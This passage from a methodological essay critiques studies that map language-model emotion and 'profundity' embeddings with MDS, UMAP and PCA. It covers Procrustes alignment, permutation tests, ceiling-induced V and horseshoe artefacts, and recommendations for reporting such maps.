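An MDS map has no fixed orientation or scale, so they first had to line it up with the scores. Procrustes alignment does this by centring both sets of points and then finding the rotation (with a flip if necessary) and the single scale factor that bring them closest together. If X is the model's map, Y the human scores, R the rotation and a the scale factor, the fit is

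R² = 1 − ‖aXR − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

A perfect match gives 1, but even unrelated maps score above 0 because some rotation always improves the fit. Borg aligned pairs of random maps with 15 points each and found an average correlation of 0.354, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.13.

Choi and Weber therefore ran a permutation test, shuffling the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeating the alignment each time. They also repeated the test with UMAP in place of MDS. The table shows how many layers had a significant fit:

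| Method | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | LLaMA-3-70B (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical MDS | 36 | 17 | 34 |
| UMAP | 41 | 10 | 34 |

About two layers would be significant by chance in each of the smaller models, and four in the largest. The layers aren't independent, because each adds to the hidden states of the one before and all of them process the same comments, so 36 significant layers are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments. In Mistral, the significant layers included all of the last 14, and in LLaMA they were also mostly late ones.

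The counts also don't show how close the fit is. Judging by Borg's random maps of 15 points, an R² of roughly 0.3 would be enough for significance, so a layer could pass even if its map left about 70 percent of the variation in the human scores unexplained.

As a further check, Choi and Weber averaged the hidden states of all correct comments for each emotion and used the cosine distances between these averages instead of the classifier. The fit was significant in all layers, so the result doesn't depend on the classifier, with its floor, ceiling and small test sets. They entered the cosine distances without taking square roots and set negative eigenvalues to zero, which distorts the map. But the comparison remains fair because the shuffled labels are tested on the same distorted map.

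The cosine maps of Mistral's early layers matched the human scores, which casts doubt on Choi and Weber's suggestion that those layers don't yet encode any coherent emotional structure. They made that suggestion because the classifier-based maps showed no sensible layout there. The classifier may have been too noisy to detect a pattern that was already present, and in early layers that pattern could come largely from individual words such as "thanks" and "hate".

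### What the shuffled labels rule out

The permutation test shows that the emotions' positions on the map are related to their human scores. This is impressive given how little of the variation the map captures. Choi and Weber made the map without the scores and used them only to rotate, flip and scale it.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) had language models rate emotion words for valence and arousal, then used regression to find the directions in the models' hidden states that best reproduced these ratings. The fitted directions matched the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Plotted along these directions, the emotions form a circle, as in a well-known psychological model. Because the study chose the axes to fit the ratings, their agreement with the ratings is much weaker evidence than the same agreement would be on an MDS map.

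A map that only separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions could fit better than shuffled labels, so passing the permutation test doesn't show that a map has both human dimensions. The test also doesn't rule out that word counts alone could produce the pattern, since comments labelled "gratitude" tend to contain different words from comments labelled "anger". Choi and Weber don't compare their maps with maps made from static word vectors.

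### A V shape that needs no arousal

In human ratings, strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, so a plot of valence against arousal looks like a V. Choi and Weber also note that the maps of all three models have a similar shape, with neutral near the vertex and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms.

A distance measure with a maximum value can produce this V shape from valence alone, without any difference in arousal. Suppose the distance between two emotions is the accuracy of a classifier that separates them, and that accuracy is 0.95 for anger and neutral, 0.95 for neutral and joy, and 1 for anger and joy. If the three lay on a straight line with neutral in the middle, the distance from anger to joy would be 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9, but accuracy cannot exceed 1. The three distances instead form a triangle, with neutral at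 the vertex of the V, 0.81 from the line between anger and joy.

Diaconis and colleagues found this effect when they mapped 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they voted differently in 2005. They used a distance that levels off for pairs who disagree a lot, and the map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. They prove that items evenly spaced along a line produce a horseshoe when the distance levels off in this way. The first coordinate follows the order of the items, and the second separates the middle from both ends.

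Arousal also separates neutral emotions from both ends of the valence scale, so an artificial V would closely match the human V. The permutation test can't distinguish between these explanations. A more direct check would compare emotions that are about equally unpleasant but differ in arousal, such as anger and sadness. If the second axis consistently separates such pairs, the ceiling can't fully explain that axis.

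Choi and Weber's other analysis is consistent with a single bent line. They used Isomap, which measures distance along chains of neighbouring points and can therefore straighten a curve. In one dimension, it preserved neighbourhoods better than classical MDS, by 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral on a scale from 0 to 1. With more dimensions, the difference was below 0.03. They attribute the improvement to the V shape of human emotion, but a valence scale bent by the ceiling could give the same result.

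They also tested whether the V matters for the model's output. In LLaMA, they added the direction from anger to joy, or its reverse, to the hidden states while the model wrote single sentences. Three people rated the sentences without knowing the condition. Pleasantness averaged 7.29 out of 10 after a push towards joy and 1.08 after a push towards anger, so the direction clearly affects the output. But the push towards anger also made most sentences incoherent. If the emotions lie along a V, going through neutral should keep the hidden states closer to those the model normally produces, and so make the sentences more coherent. However, coherence did not improve, with ratings of 2.47 for the direct push and 2.40 for the push through neutral.

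### A map that retains 40 percent of the variation

Better vectors can produce a much less diffuse map. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, studied 171 emotions in six versions of Gemma 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion on a shared set of topics. An emotion's vector is the average hidden state over its stories minus the average over all stories, with the directions along which hidden states vary most in unemotional dialogues removed. Averaging over so many stories cancels much of the noise that makes the distances between emotions more equal.

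Hollowell mapped these vectors with PCA. The first axis accounted for 27 to 32 percent of the variation and the second for 13 to 14 percent, for a combined 40 to 45 percent. If 171 items were all equally distant from one another, two axes would account for only 1.2 percent.

Hollowell had human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of the emotions. Across the six models, the first axis correlated with valence at 0.71 to 0.78 and the second with arousal at 0.36 to 0.67. Both correlations were significant in every model in a test with 5,000 shuffles. The evidence for a valence axis is therefore strong, while the evidence for an arousal axis is weaker and varies more between models.

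Hollowell also built vectors for the same stories from input token vectors alone, without running any of the model's layers. These vectors still correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51, so a fair part of the valence axis is present in the words of the stories before the model processes any context. The correlations with arousal were only 0.12 to 0.18 and not significant, which suggests that the arousal axis depends more on the later layers. A similar baseline for Choi and Weber's Reddit comments would show how much of their result comes from the words.

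To check stability, Hollowell resampled the stories at random 1,000 times. The correlation with valence typically changed by 0.003 and the one with arousal by 0.009 to 0.023. These small changes show that 1,200 stories per emotion are plenty, but the test doesn't show whether stories written by people or by a different model would give the same map. The emotion families were less stable than the axes. When Hollowell sorted the emotions into ten groups several times from different random starts, the groupings agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.66 to 0.72 on an index where 1 means identical.

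### Profound, pseudo-profound and mundane statements

A map can also fail to show a distinction that is clearly present in the vectors. For a 2026 student report, *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs*, Thomas collected 600 statements: 200 quotations from writers and philosophers, 200 impressive-sounding but empty sentences from a template program (such as "Our inner self reveals itself as the doorway to compassion"), and 200 mundane remarks written with the help of Claude. For each statement, Thomas averaged the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3 8B into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

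A linear classifier sorted the statements into the three categories with 98.33 percent accuracy. Thomas describes errors on two of 120 test statements, both of them quotations. Average accuracy over five different splits of the data was 98 percent.

Thomas then mapped the cosine distances in three dimensions with metric MDS. The mundane statements formed a largely separate cluster, but the profound and pseudo-profound ones partly overlapped. Thomas doesn't report how well a classifier does with only the three map coordinates, so we can't measure how much classification accuracy is lost by reducing the embeddings to three dimensions. The map preserved the distances fairly well overall, with a stress of 0.20 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between the original distances and those on the map.

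These results are compatible because a classifier and a map use different information. Suppose two groups of statements differ by 0.2 along one direction, in which the members of each group hardly vary, and any two statements are about 1 apart in the remaining directions. Two statements from the same group are then about 1 apart, and two from different groups are about √(1 + 0.04) = 1.02 apart. The classifier can use that one direction and make no errors, whereas MDS uses only the distances, which are nearly equal. Thomas rightly concludes that the categories overlap on the map because information was lost, and that the model's vectors do distinguish them.

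The high accuracy doesn't show that the vectors encode profundity, though. Each category came from a different kind of source, and Thomas acknowledges that style or genre could explain the separation. The program made its 200 sentences from 130 templates, so the classifier could learn to recognise a template. Word frequency alone also separates the profound statements from the pseudo-profound ones fairly well. On a logarithmic scale, the profound statements averaged 5.95 and the pseudo-profound ones 5.26, with standard deviations of about 0.4. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a single cut-off would sort about 82 percent of these statements correctly.

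The map's first axis had a correlation of 0.66 with concreteness, the degree to which a statement's words refer to things people can see or touch, and almost no correlation with word frequency (−0.01). Thomas infers that this axis represents concrete versus abstract language, not profundity.

That may be right, but the correlation can't establish it, because the mundane statements were much more concrete than the others. Given the averages and standard deviations Thomas reports, an axis that recorded only whether a statement was mundane would have a correlation with concreteness of about 0.67, almost exactly the observed value. One could separate the two explanations by computing the correlation within each category. If more concrete quotations within a category lie nearer to the mundane end than more abstract ones, the axis does follow concreteness.

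Thomas also asked the chat version of Llama-3 to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 180 of the statements, and mapped the ratings. The categories overlapped more, and Thomas suggests that training on human feedback may have blurred the distinction. But this comparison changes the method as well as the model. The chat model's ratings were somewhat noisy, differing by an average of seven points out of 100 when the order of the two statements was reversed, and noise alone would make the categories overlap more. Mapping the chat model's hidden states would have been a fairer comparison.

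### The "chair" plots

Sankar and Sen followed both of their "chair" tests with a UMAP plot. The words and sentences they considered most similar to the reference again lay closest to it, which they present as further support for the embeddings.

However, the plots use the same vectors as the cosine similarities. If "sofa" has a high cosine similarity to "chair", UMAP should place the two words close together, because it is designed to keep neighbours together. Seeing them there mainly confirms that UMAP worked as designed. If the embeddings misrepresented a word, the table and the plot would probably both be wrong in the same way.

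Independent evidence must come from another source, such as human ratings of the same words. A plot of so few items also isn't needed to make the data easier to read, because four sentences have only six distances between them, which fit in a small table without distortion.

### Reporting a map

A reader can judge a map only if the researcher states how much of the data it represents. For PCA and classical MDS, this is the share of variation along each plotted axis, which the reader can compare with 2/(n − 1). For other kinds of MDS, the researcher should report the stress, the number of items, the number of dimensions and the type of MDS. The researcher should also state which distance they used and, if it was cosine distance, whether they took its square root before scaling.

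The map should be stable when the data change a little. A researcher can redraw the texts at random, as Hollowell did, or leave out one item at a time, and compare the resulting maps after Procrustes alignment. Non-metric MDS needs an additional check because the program can produce different maps from different starting arrangements. Borg and Mair (2017), in *The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling*, found that many two-dimensional maps of the same data can have excellent stress and still differ substantially.

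Mair and colleagues describe a procedure for this situation. The researcher runs the program from many starting points and, among the maps with acceptable stress, chooses the one that is easiest to interpret. This is reasonable for exploring data, but it would undermine a test of whether embeddings capture meaning, because the researcher would be choosing the map that looks most meaningful and then using its appearance as evidence.

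Shuffling the distances tests whether a map fits better than a map of random data would. Mair and colleagues did this for a map of nine ratings of managers, which had a stress value of 0.241, and found that 29 percent of the shuffled versions fit at least as well. For a map of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which had a stress value of 0.184, fewer than one in 1,000 did.

Shuffling the labels, as Choi and Weber did, tests whether the positions on the map agree with outside scores. Those scores should come from people or another independent source, and the researcher should choose them before looking at the map. Correlating the axes with surface features such as word frequency and text length also helps, as does making the same map from static word vectors.
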